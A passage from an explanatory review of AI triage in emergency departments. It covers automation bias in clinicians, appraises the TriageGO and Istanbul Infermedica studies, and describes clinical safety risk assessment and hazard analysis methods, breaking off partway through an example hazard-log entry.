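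## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of an AI tool's mistakes, but in several experiments wrong advice made their decisions worse. Yet many claims that the tools are safe assume that a nurse or doctor will stop the errors. Clinicians also ignore a lot of correct advice.

### What a check requires

When a risk score rates a 74-year-old man with early sepsis as low-risk, the triage nurse can correct the mistake only if she notices the score, judges that it is wrong, has the time and authority to overrule it, and moves him up the queue. If each of these four steps goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others, she corrects only about two thirds of such errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

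Clinicians are probably less likely to notice when the AI misses an emergency than when it raises a false alarm. A nurse can question a false sepsis alert that appears on her screen, but when the tool fails to flag a patient with sepsis, she sees no message to question.

Clinicians may miss an AI's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In a 2010 analysis summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide their attention. People who trust a machine with one task turn their attention to others, which suggests that the bias would be worse in a busy department.

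Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. One cause is alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alerts are false. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes nurses tiring of sepsis alerts that interrupt them over patients who clearly aren't at risk. Only about one in eight patients flagged by Epic's older sepsis alert had sepsis. A nurse who dismisses such an alert is usually right, so the habit is hard to break. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of bedside AI, cites evidence that even accurate tools brought no benefit if they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue.

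A nurse may also recognise an error but follow the software anyway, because she expects to be blamed if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls for clear policies on who is responsible when clinicians use AI advice.

### When the check makes things worse

If a tool misses 10% of emergencies and staff catch half of those, 5% of emergencies go unrecognised. But staff can also overrule the tool's correct ratings. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 emergencies.

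| Emergencies missed by | Among the 900 the tool flags | Among the 100 it doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Nurses alone | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Nurses with the tool | 90 | 50 | 140 |

The tool fails to flag 100 emergency patients. The nurses catch 50 of them and miss the other 50. Without the tool, they would have missed only 20, so automation bias accounts for 30 of the misses. The nurses also dismiss a tenth of the tool's correct flags. Together, the nurses and the tool miss more emergencies than either would alone.

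Even if staff catch half of the emergencies the tool misses, they miss more overall than the tool alone would once they overrule more than 5.6% of its correct flags, or about one in 18. The limit is lower for better tools, at about one in 38 for a tool that misses only 5% of emergencies. This calculation leaves out false alarms. Dismissing those shortens the wait for other patients, which may justify overruling a few correct flags.

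Real doctors can also do worse than the tool they are checking. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

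The study's counts imply that the LLM alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors improved with its help but would have improved more by always accepting its answer. In this study, they lost far more accuracy by not using its correct answers than by being misled by its wrong ones. Of their 128 final errors, 67 came after the LLM had given them the right answer, and only 17 came after a doctor abandoned a correct answer on seeing a wrong one.

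### Experiments with wrong advice

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which breathing no longer supplies the body properly, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7% (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). By these figures, a model that was biased in more than about one case in five would lower accuracy overall.

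*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a smaller trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and for half of the physicians the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

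Physicians given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Useful advice should raise scores when it is correct, which would produce a gap between the groups even if the flawed advice did no harm.

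*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest drop in accuracy, which comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but a department can't count on having its most experienced doctor check every scan.

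Wrong readings also lead to unneeded treatment in real practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

But doctors don't always follow bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians each reviewed up to six difficult sepsis cases and chose how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The AI had performed well on past patients overall but less well on complicated ones like these. Always following its single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment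 choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

These physicians were still drawn towards the AI's recommendations. They chose its exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, whereas unaided physicians chose that plan in 8.0%, and the shift was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many chose a similar but better plan. Some said that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. The finding may not carry over to discharge, because physicians can't adjust a decision to send someone home by small amounts, as they can a dose.

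### Good advice left unused

The randomised study in NOHARM, a project that rated the harm in LLM treatment plans, found that physicians underused a strong model. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 physicians, 21 of them in emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Software scored the plans against specialists' ratings and gave more weight to errors that could cause serious harm.

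Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and when they used it, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Their plans combined with all of its suggestions would have scored higher than either alone, so each included appropriate steps that the other lacked.

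Some of the apparent omissions may be harmless, because the scoring software often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it, and a doctor may arrange a follow-up visit without writing it down. The cases were also not emergencies. But forgetting a scan or antibiotic could plausibly lead to undertreatment in an emergency department too, and here the correct advice had already been on the screen.

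Earlier trials found a similar gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with an LLM and 74% without, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. A later trial of treatment decisions found a clearer benefit. BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025) reports that answers with potential for mild to moderate harm fell from 5.3% to 3.7% when physicians used the chatbot. Potential for severe harm hardly changed, and physicians using the chatbot spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, which is hard to spare in a busy emergency department.

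### Do explanations, uncertainty or deciding first help?

Explanations have the weakest support of the common remedies. In the 2023 experiment, some clinicians saw images marking what the model had relied on. When the model was biased, they were 2.3 points more accurate than clinicians who saw no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that adding an LLM's reasoning didn't make up for biased answers.

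Citations may even make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians sometimes had the right answer when the LLM was wrong. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no source supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the cause may run the other way, since doctors who already find an answer convincing may read its sources more generously.

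A tool can also indicate uncertainty by withholding doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. When the AI had no reliable prediction for a condition, some clinicians saw the wrong prediction and others saw a message that the AI was deferring to them.

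| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. But the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and a real tool would show some wrong predictions.

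The experiment didn't test showing a probability alongside each prediction. Its results suggest that leaving the urgency level blank in triage could be risky and that an instruction such as "repeat the vital signs" might be safer, but these studies didn't test that either.

Another option is to have the nurse record her own level before she sees the tool's. Studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review found that deciding first can make people less likely to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. This can guard against automation bias, but it can also lead people to reject more good suggestions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI whether it gave the first or second opinion, but neither order clearly beat the AI alone.

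Having a nurse record her own triage level before seeing the tool's is still worth the few seconds it takes, because the hospital can then count how often the tool corrects her and how often it misleads her. Without that record, a final level that matches the tool's could reflect either independent agreement or automation bias.

The effect of training is harder to judge. The Pakistani physicians scored lower with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training. In the experiment with withheld predictions, the share of needed treatments that clinicians omitted was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it among those who had used decision support before, and 13 points higher among the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

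### How emergency work differs from written cases

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM advice have used fixed written cases. A triage nurse has three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. The sepsis physicians took less time, a median of 106 seconds per decision, but they were given all the facts, whereas a triage nurse has to collect them from the patient while others wait.

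Time pressure probably makes wrong AI advice more harmful, but there is little direct evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it seemed to make these errors larger.

AI advice can still help clinicians who are short of time. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians from six health systems limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with both AI recommendations and a summary of the patient's data than with no AI, even though some recommendations were deliberately wrong. The summary alone brought no clear improvement. Some participants used the recommendations to check their own decisions,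 while others thought the recommendations could bias those decisions.

Planted errors in these experiments are also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. Three of the six AI recommendations were wrong in the Pakistani trial, and 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram study. A nurse whose tool is wrong once in 100 patients may go weeks without noticing an error and stop looking for one. The experiments can't measure how well she would catch errors that rare, and she could miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

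Unlike the participants in these studies, the nurse can see that the man is grey and sweating, which his risk score can't take into account. Her check is more valuable when she has information the tool lacks than when she rereads the same numbers. A department that wants the check to work should therefore protect the time she spends looking at the patient and let her raise an urgency level without asking permission.

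## What happened where hospitals put AI triage into use?

After three American emergency departments introduced an AI triage tool called TriageGO, patients moved through faster and nurses recognised more of the critically ill. A hospital in Istanbul reported that AI triage cut the odds of death by 61%. Neither result shows that AI triage made patients safer, because the American study didn't follow patients after they left the department and the Istanbul figures are inconsistent with each other.

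### How TriageGO arrives at a level

TriageGO is a risk score that recommends an ESI level. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe the steps.

1. The software reads what staff record on arrival: age, sex, how the patient got there, the complaint, vital signs and current medical problems.
2. A model fitted to that particular hospital estimates three probabilities. One is for critical care, meaning intensive care or death in hospital. Another is for emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next. The last is for admission.
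3. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5.
4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a few words on which facts about the patient led to it.
5. The nurse assigns the level, which may differ from the recommended one.

The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. This technique is older than LLMs and does not generate text.

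Step 3 changes what the lower levels mean. The ESI bases them on the resources a patient will need, whereas TriageGO uses the chance of admission. The patient with the swollen leg is level 3 on the ESI but will probably go home with tablets even if there is a clot, so TriageGO might well recommend level 4. Some of the shift towards lower levels after TriageGO's introduction may come from this change of definition rather than from better or worse judgement of danger.

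### Three departments before and after

Taylor and colleagues published the main study of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System. The first launch was in May 2021 and the last in April 2023. The table uses counts from Levin and colleagues.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
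| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Level 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Left before a decision on their care | 1,940 (2.3%) | 1,985 (2.2%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses also gave a high urgency level to a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the study at length. The size of the gain is less certain because AI CERTs' figures for Black and white patients are second-hand.

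This is the most encouraging result in the study. Nurses caught more critically ill patients without assigning more people to level 1 or 2, even though visits rose by 9%. If the patients were similar in both periods, the nurses became better at telling who was critically ill, which should reduce both misses and false alarms.

The time savings are harder to credit to the software. After adjusting for other differences, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to it. But they also found that high-acuity patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner. The wait for an intensive care bed depends mainly on whether one is free, so this is a surprisingly large effect for a triage level, and something else had probably changed as well.

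The change of season could explain the shorter stays. Comparing the six months before a launch with the six months after it means comparing different halves of the year. At the department that started in April 2023, the "before" period ran from October to April and the "after" period from April to October. At the one that started in May 2021, the "before" period included the pandemic winter. Hospitals are usually fuller in winter, so stays might have become shorter without any new software. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends may have distorted their results.

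The launches were nearly two years apart, so departments that didn't yet have the tool could have served as a comparison for those that did. The hospitals could also have chosen the launch order at random, as in a stepped-wedge trial, which would have required few extra resources and made the results much more convincing.

The study also found that nurses who often agreed with the software did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed often may have been better nurses who knew when to follow the recommendation, so the finding doesn't show that nurses should agree more. Automation bias may also have affected the results, because the nurses saw the recommendation before they assigned a level.

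### Who was moved down?

After the launch, nurses gave level 4 or 5 to 32,300 patients. If they had kept giving those levels to 23.9% of patients, the number would have been about 21,800. So roughly 10,500 patients, or 11.5% of visits, received a low urgency level but would probably have received a more urgent one six months earlier.

Most of these changes may well have been right. Nurses at Kaiser often overtriaged low-acuity patients, who then stayed longer than other low-acuity patients. A tool that sends these patients to the fast-track area helps them and frees beds in the main department.

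But the study can't show how many of the 10,500 were moved down wrongly. Its sensitivity figure measures how many critically ill patients get level 1 or 2, and doesn't distinguish between those who get level 3 and those who get level 4 or 5. In a hypothetical example, nurses without the tool give 70 of every 100 critically ill patients level 1 or 2, 28 level 3, and two level 4 or 5. With the tool, they give 74 level 1 or 2, 20 level 3, and six level 4 or 5. Sensitivity has risen, but three times as many critically ill patients are sent to an area meant for sprains and sore throats. A hospital that uses TriageGO could easily look up its own numbers.

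A bigger gap is that Taylor and colleagues didn't follow patients who went home. After the emergency department, they recorded only whether admitted patients needed intensive care or died in hospital. As in the Kaiser studies, a patient who got level 4, went home and died there two days later would count as correctly triaged. If this happened to one in 500 of the 10,500 patients, 21 people would have died, and neither the median stay nor the sensitivity would show it. Finding them would require searching for return visits and deaths over the following days.

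According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, after the launch of AI triage, chest pain became more common among patients with a low urgency level. This warrants investigation, although most chest pain is harmless and a rapid ECG would catch many of the heart attacks among these patients. An ECG would not catch a torn aorta, and a low urgency level is especially dangerous for patients who have one.

The share of patients who left before a decision on their care hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, because more patients might have left if the tool had kept many sick people in the waiting room. But shorter stays should have lowered the share, so the result is also slightly disappointing.

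### The business case depends on extra patients

Levin and colleagues used the same visits to estimate TriageGO's financial value to the hospitals. Revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million, mostly because the departments saw 9.6% more patients, not counting those who walked out. How much of the increase was profit depends on how one counts costs.

One method treats 70% of costs as fixed, because a department has to staff its rooms at night whether or not anyone comes. Extra patients therefore add little cost, and the operating margin rose by $12.6 million. The other method, common in public policy, assigns the same average cost to every visit, and by this method the margin rose by only $0.9 million. For a tool that shortens stays by 5%, a full department could pay at most $66.02 per visit and still break even by the first method, or $4.69 by the second. The baseline margin of 5.8%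 is an assumption based on national data, not the hospitals' accounts.

The $12.6 million figure probably overstates the tool's benefit. Stays that are 5% shorter make room for about 5.3% more patients, so the rest of the 9.6% increase must have had another cause, perhaps people returning to hospitals after the pandemic. The break-even price of $66.02 implies a gain of about $5.6 million for a 5% improvement, less than half of the $12.6 million.

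The model counts revenue from every additional patient with a minor complaint but leaves out harm to patients, so a missed emergency costs nothing. A hospital that fills the freed beds with new patients is as busy as before, so anyone the tool misses still waits in a crowded department. If the number of patients doesn't rise, the break-even price falls to $8.00 per visit, and the hospital recovers that amount only by cutting overtime and agency staff.

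Several researchers who studied TriageGO stand to gain from its success. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology, and Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher, sells it. The university, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties. Levin and Hinson also work for Danaher Diagnostics, and Danaher paid for the economic study. Andrew Taylor, who led the *NEJM AI* study, reports research funding from another Danaher subsidiary. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the team has published its economic model for others to check. But nobody without a stake in the product has yet replicated the main finding, so an independent study would be more useful than another from the same group.

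### The trial in Istanbul

The most dramatic claim for AI triage comes from a busy public hospital in Istanbul's Esenyurt district. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage methods on 18,000 adults over 23 days in October 2024, with nurses using each method on 6,000 patients. The methods were the ESI, the Manchester scale and software from the Polish company Infermedica. With the software, the nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, answers follow-up questions and gets an urgency category.

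| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Triage errors found in chart review | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |
| Lowest and highest satisfaction score | 8 and 10 | 7 and 9 | 6 and 8 |

The odds of dying in the department were 0.39 times as high with Infermedica as with the Manchester scale (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Infermedica advertises this result as "61% lower odds of mortality" and says it neither conducted nor sponsored the study. Boğa reports no ties to the company.

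The tables don't give the number of deaths, but the confidence interval allows a rough estimate, because more deaths make the interval narrower. The interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.098 on a logarithmic scale. With 6,000 patients in each group, that implies about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with the Manchester scale, or somewhat more if adjustment for other factors widened the interval.

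So about 6% of the Manchester patients would have died before leaving the emergency department. That is hard to believe, because the study excluded everyone who arrived unstable or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. In Mansella's study, only 1.6% of admitted level 3 patients with low lactate died during their entire hospital stay. The Istanbul patients were older than those in a typical waiting room, with almost as many aged 76 to 85 as aged 26 to 35, but their age can't explain hundreds of deaths among patients who were stable on arrival.

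### Could better sorting save that many lives?

The estimate implies about 220 fewer deaths with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale, or one life saved for every 27 patients. Triage would most obviously save lives by getting sick patients to a doctor sooner, and average waits differed by 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues estimated that mortality from septic shock rises by 1.8 percentage points per hour of delay. At that rate, a 20-minute delay would account for about 36 deaths if all 6,000 patients had septic shock. Hardly any of them can have had it, because the study excluded unstable patients.

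The difference in waits is hard to explain, because all the patients came to the same department in the same three weeks, and seeing patients in a different order doesn't shorten the queue. Boğa suggests that the software made triage itself quicker, but triage usually takes three to five minutes, so even eliminating it would not save 20 minutes.

Differences between the groups are a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap. Boğa defined "poor risk" by the patient's vital signs and symptoms and applied the same definition to all three groups. Random allocation should then have spread these patients evenly, but the Manchester group had 1,198 and the Infermedica group 593, a difference too large to be due to chance. If most deaths occurred among poor-risk patients, the Manchester group would have had about twice as many deaths whatever method the nurses used. Boğa adjusted for vital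 signs and other illnesses, but such adjustment is seldom complete. Elsewhere the paper describes the risk groups as a product of the triage methods. If that is right, they are a poor guide to how ill the patients were.

It is also unclear how patients ended up in each group. The abstract says that they were randomised, while the discussion calls the study observational. The study excluded people who visited more than once during the study period and people transferred elsewhere after treatment. A triage nurse can't know either in advance, so at least some of the selection must have happened afterwards. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient. It waived individual consent because the study used anonymised routine data and involved no direct intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's routine triage uses a three-colour scale, so all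 three methods differed from routine practice. The paper mentions no trial registration, and no attempt to keep the doctors or chart reviewers from knowing which method was used for each patient.

Some of the numbers don't fit the methods either. Two doctors reviewed 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the reported error rates of 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70% don't correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 300. The table gives the errors out of 6,000 instead. About 71% of patients answered the satisfaction survey, yet the table lists scores for all 18,000. In each group the scores cover exactly three points, and their spread is almost exactly what it would be if equal numbers of patients had chosen each point, a pattern rarely seen in real surveys.

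An earlier paper from the same hospital has similar problems. *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes* (Boğa, 2025) compared the ESI with the Manchester scale in 12,000 patients at around the same time, without AI. One table lists 59 deaths with the ESI and 170 with the Manchester scale, but another lists 122 and 328. The paper reports that 1.5% of ESI patients needed a high level of resources, compared with 41.4% in the 2026 paper.

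Careless reporting could explain some of this, but only the patient-level data can show whether it does. Until someone outside the hospital has checked those data, the odds ratio of 0.39 should not count as evidence that AI triage saves lives. Boğa is more cautious than Infermedica's advertisement and says several times that the study can't establish cause and effect.

*Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* notes that there is little evidence on whether introducing formal triage improves patients' outcomes in poorer countries. A 2023 review of this question found only 16 studies, all with a before-and-after design. If the benefit of having any triage system is so poorly documented, replacing one system with another is unlikely to prevent most deaths.

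### Other studies with real patients

Most other prospective studies stop before the stage at which harm could be seen. Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found six studies, published between 2021 and 2023. A Korean tool that turned speech into triage notes saved nurses time. A Chinese model, tested on 22,272 patients, had a mistriage rate of 0.9%, compared with 1.2% for the usual system. The other four studies tested how well a tool predicted urgency or admission, or agreed with staff.

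One of those four came close to measuring danger to patients. In a German department, 378 patients entered their symptoms into an app called Ada, and researchers compared its advice with the Manchester scale. The app undertriaged 8.9% of them, and following its advice could have put 5.3% in a hazardous situation. Nobody followed it, so these are potential harms. The review's abstract mistakenly lists the 8.9% as a reduction in mistriage.

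Mount Sinai in New York ran a much larger test in September and October 2024. Nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's over 46,912 visits, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that more than 500 nurses took part.

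The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were admitted, and the nurses identified 64.8%. The reported figures imply about 9,200 admissions, so the model identified roughly 550 more than the nurses did. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's brought no improvement. This weighs somewhat against the idea that a nurse and a tool will correct each other's mistakes, though predicting an admission is a different task from noticing that someone is about to collapse. An early prediction might help a hospital find a bed sooner, but this study measured only whether the predictions were right.

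Alomari and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with emergency physicians in Riyadh was also prospective. It covered only 138 patients and excluded anyone who needed immediate resuscitation, so it too provides little evidence about the most dangerous errors.

By the summer of 2025, nine emergency departments in Shanghai were using the same AI triage system, which takes vital signs from the hospital's records, interprets the patient's complaint and recommends one of four triage levels. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses there who had used the system for at least three months. The survey covered what makes nurses willing to use it and did not measure what happened to their patients.

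Randomised evidence is even scarcer. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* is the protocol for a Dutch pilot trial of a score that predicts death within 31 days from age, sex and blood tests from the first two hours. Its researchers believed it was the first randomised study of the clinical effect of such a model in an emergency department. The main outcome is how often doctors change their treatment plan after seeing the score. This is more direct evidence about patient care than the accuracy of the predictions, but a changed plan can be worse than the original.

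Excluding the Shanghai survey and the MARS-ED protocol, this section covers ten studies with results: Taylor and colleagues' study of TriageGO, the 2026 Istanbul study, the six in the review, and those from Mount Sinai and Riyadh. Only the Istanbul study compared deaths and complications between patients triaged with and without AI, and its figures are unreliable. Published studies may also make AI triage look better than it is, because hospitals that stop using a disappointing tool have little reason to publish a paper about it.

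Measuring harm properly is difficult but feasible. The RAPIDxAI trial of a heart-test tool measured it by randomising whole departments and following patients for months. A triage trial would probably need more patients, because serious harm from a wrong urgency level is rare, but the three departments in the TriageGO study alone recorded more than 90,000 visits in six months.

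## How is a tool's clinical safety assessed before use?

There are very few randomised trials of AI triage, so hospitals have to judge a tool's safety on weaker evidence. The usual method is to list the ways the tool could harm patients, rate each risk, add safeguards, rate the remaining risk and argue in writing that it is acceptable. The method is sensible, but some of the ratings depend on evidence that few hospitals have, especially about rare emergencies and harm to other patients in the queue.

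### The standards and their current status

The main international standard, ISO 14971, sets out a process for makers of medical devices, including software, to identify hazards and to estimate and evaluate the risks (ISO, 2019). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and its risk combines the severity and likelihood of that harm. ISO confirmed the standard as current in March 2025.

England has two further standards, DCB0129 for companies that make health software and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that companies that make the software must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may run hazard workshops, check the evidence that staff have reduced or accepted each risk, and review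 the hazard log. This log records every hazard with its causes, safeguards and remaining risk.

The maker and the hospital each need to do their own assessment, because the maker knows which patients were in the training data, while the hospital knows how many people one triage nurse looks after on a Saturday night and whether anyone repeats the vital signs of those who are waiting.

England introduced the two standards in 2009. The 2018 versions still apply, although a consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All 11 groups found important gaps in the standards, including in the governance of AI and interactions between complex systems.

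In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use LLMs or other generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the guidance's table of hazards, which includes users trusting the software too much, but calls the exclusion self-contradictory because LLMs fit the guidance's own definition of machine learning. Manufacturers will have to decide whether the guidance covers borderline cases, such as an LLM that can only choose one of five ESI levels.

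### From intended use to a list of hazards

The assessment starts with the tool's intended use. "Supports triage" is too vague to assess. A usable version might be "recommends an ESI level to a trained triage nurse, for adults who walk into the emergency department, after the nurse has entered a full set of vital signs". This definition excludes children, ambulance arrivals and patients at home. If nurses often skip the blood pressure on busy nights, the tool would regularly run outside its intended use.

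The next step is to look for hazards, and two common methods find different ones.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen to the patient. In a triage tool, a blood pressure reading might arrive late, the software might treat a missing temperature as normal, or the screen might still show the previous patient's triage level. In SHARD, a related method for software, the team asks what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.

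System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards through the people and machines that control what happens.

1. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient dying in the waiting room, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what. The tool advises the nurse, the nurse sets the order of the queue, and a senior nurse assigns the beds. The diagram also shows what information each of them gets back.
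3. For each action, the team asks when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about.

Step 3 might identify a scenario in which a nurse leaves a patient at level 3 for three hours because her screen doesn't show that the tool's score dates from his arrival. An FMEA could easily miss this because every part has worked as designed. FMEA is better suited to finding a broken data feed. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* makes a similar point, that methods focused on the AI function alone don't fully cover how clinicians and the AI interact.

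Teams can use both kinds of method on one system. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied SHARD and STPA to a robot that helps patients during breast X-rays, after working out the steps of the procedure with clinicians.

STPA takes a lot of staff time. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which covers a radiotherapy system at a public hospital, four medical physicists led the analysis with a clinical team of two more physicists and two radiation therapists. An equivalent team for triage should include a triage nurse and whoever manages the beds. Without them, the team may not list harm to other patients as a loss in step 1, and STPA only identifies hazards that lead to a listed loss.

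### A missed septic shock in the hazard log

The team then rates each hazard. NHS's *Core Information Standard* includes a typical risk matrix.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

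The death of one patient counts as "major" and the death of several as "catastrophic". Medium likelihood means the harm is possible, low likelihood means it could occur but usually won't, and very low likelihood means the chance is negligible or nearly so. A risk rated 4 or 5 is unacceptable. A risk rated 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, and a risk rated 2 only if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth.

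The invented entry below shows what a hospital might write for a patient much like the 74-year-old man with early sepsis, except that this patient's blood pressure has already fallen.

| | |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends level 3 for an adult with septic shock and a normal temperature |
| Causes | Most patients with sepsis in the training data had a fever. Nurses had often given similar patients level 3, and the model learned from those levels. The blood pressure was missing, and the software filled in a normal value. |
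| Effect | The patient waits without a monitor, fluids and antibiotics start late, and organs fail |
| Rating before safeguards | Major, medium likelihood: 3 |
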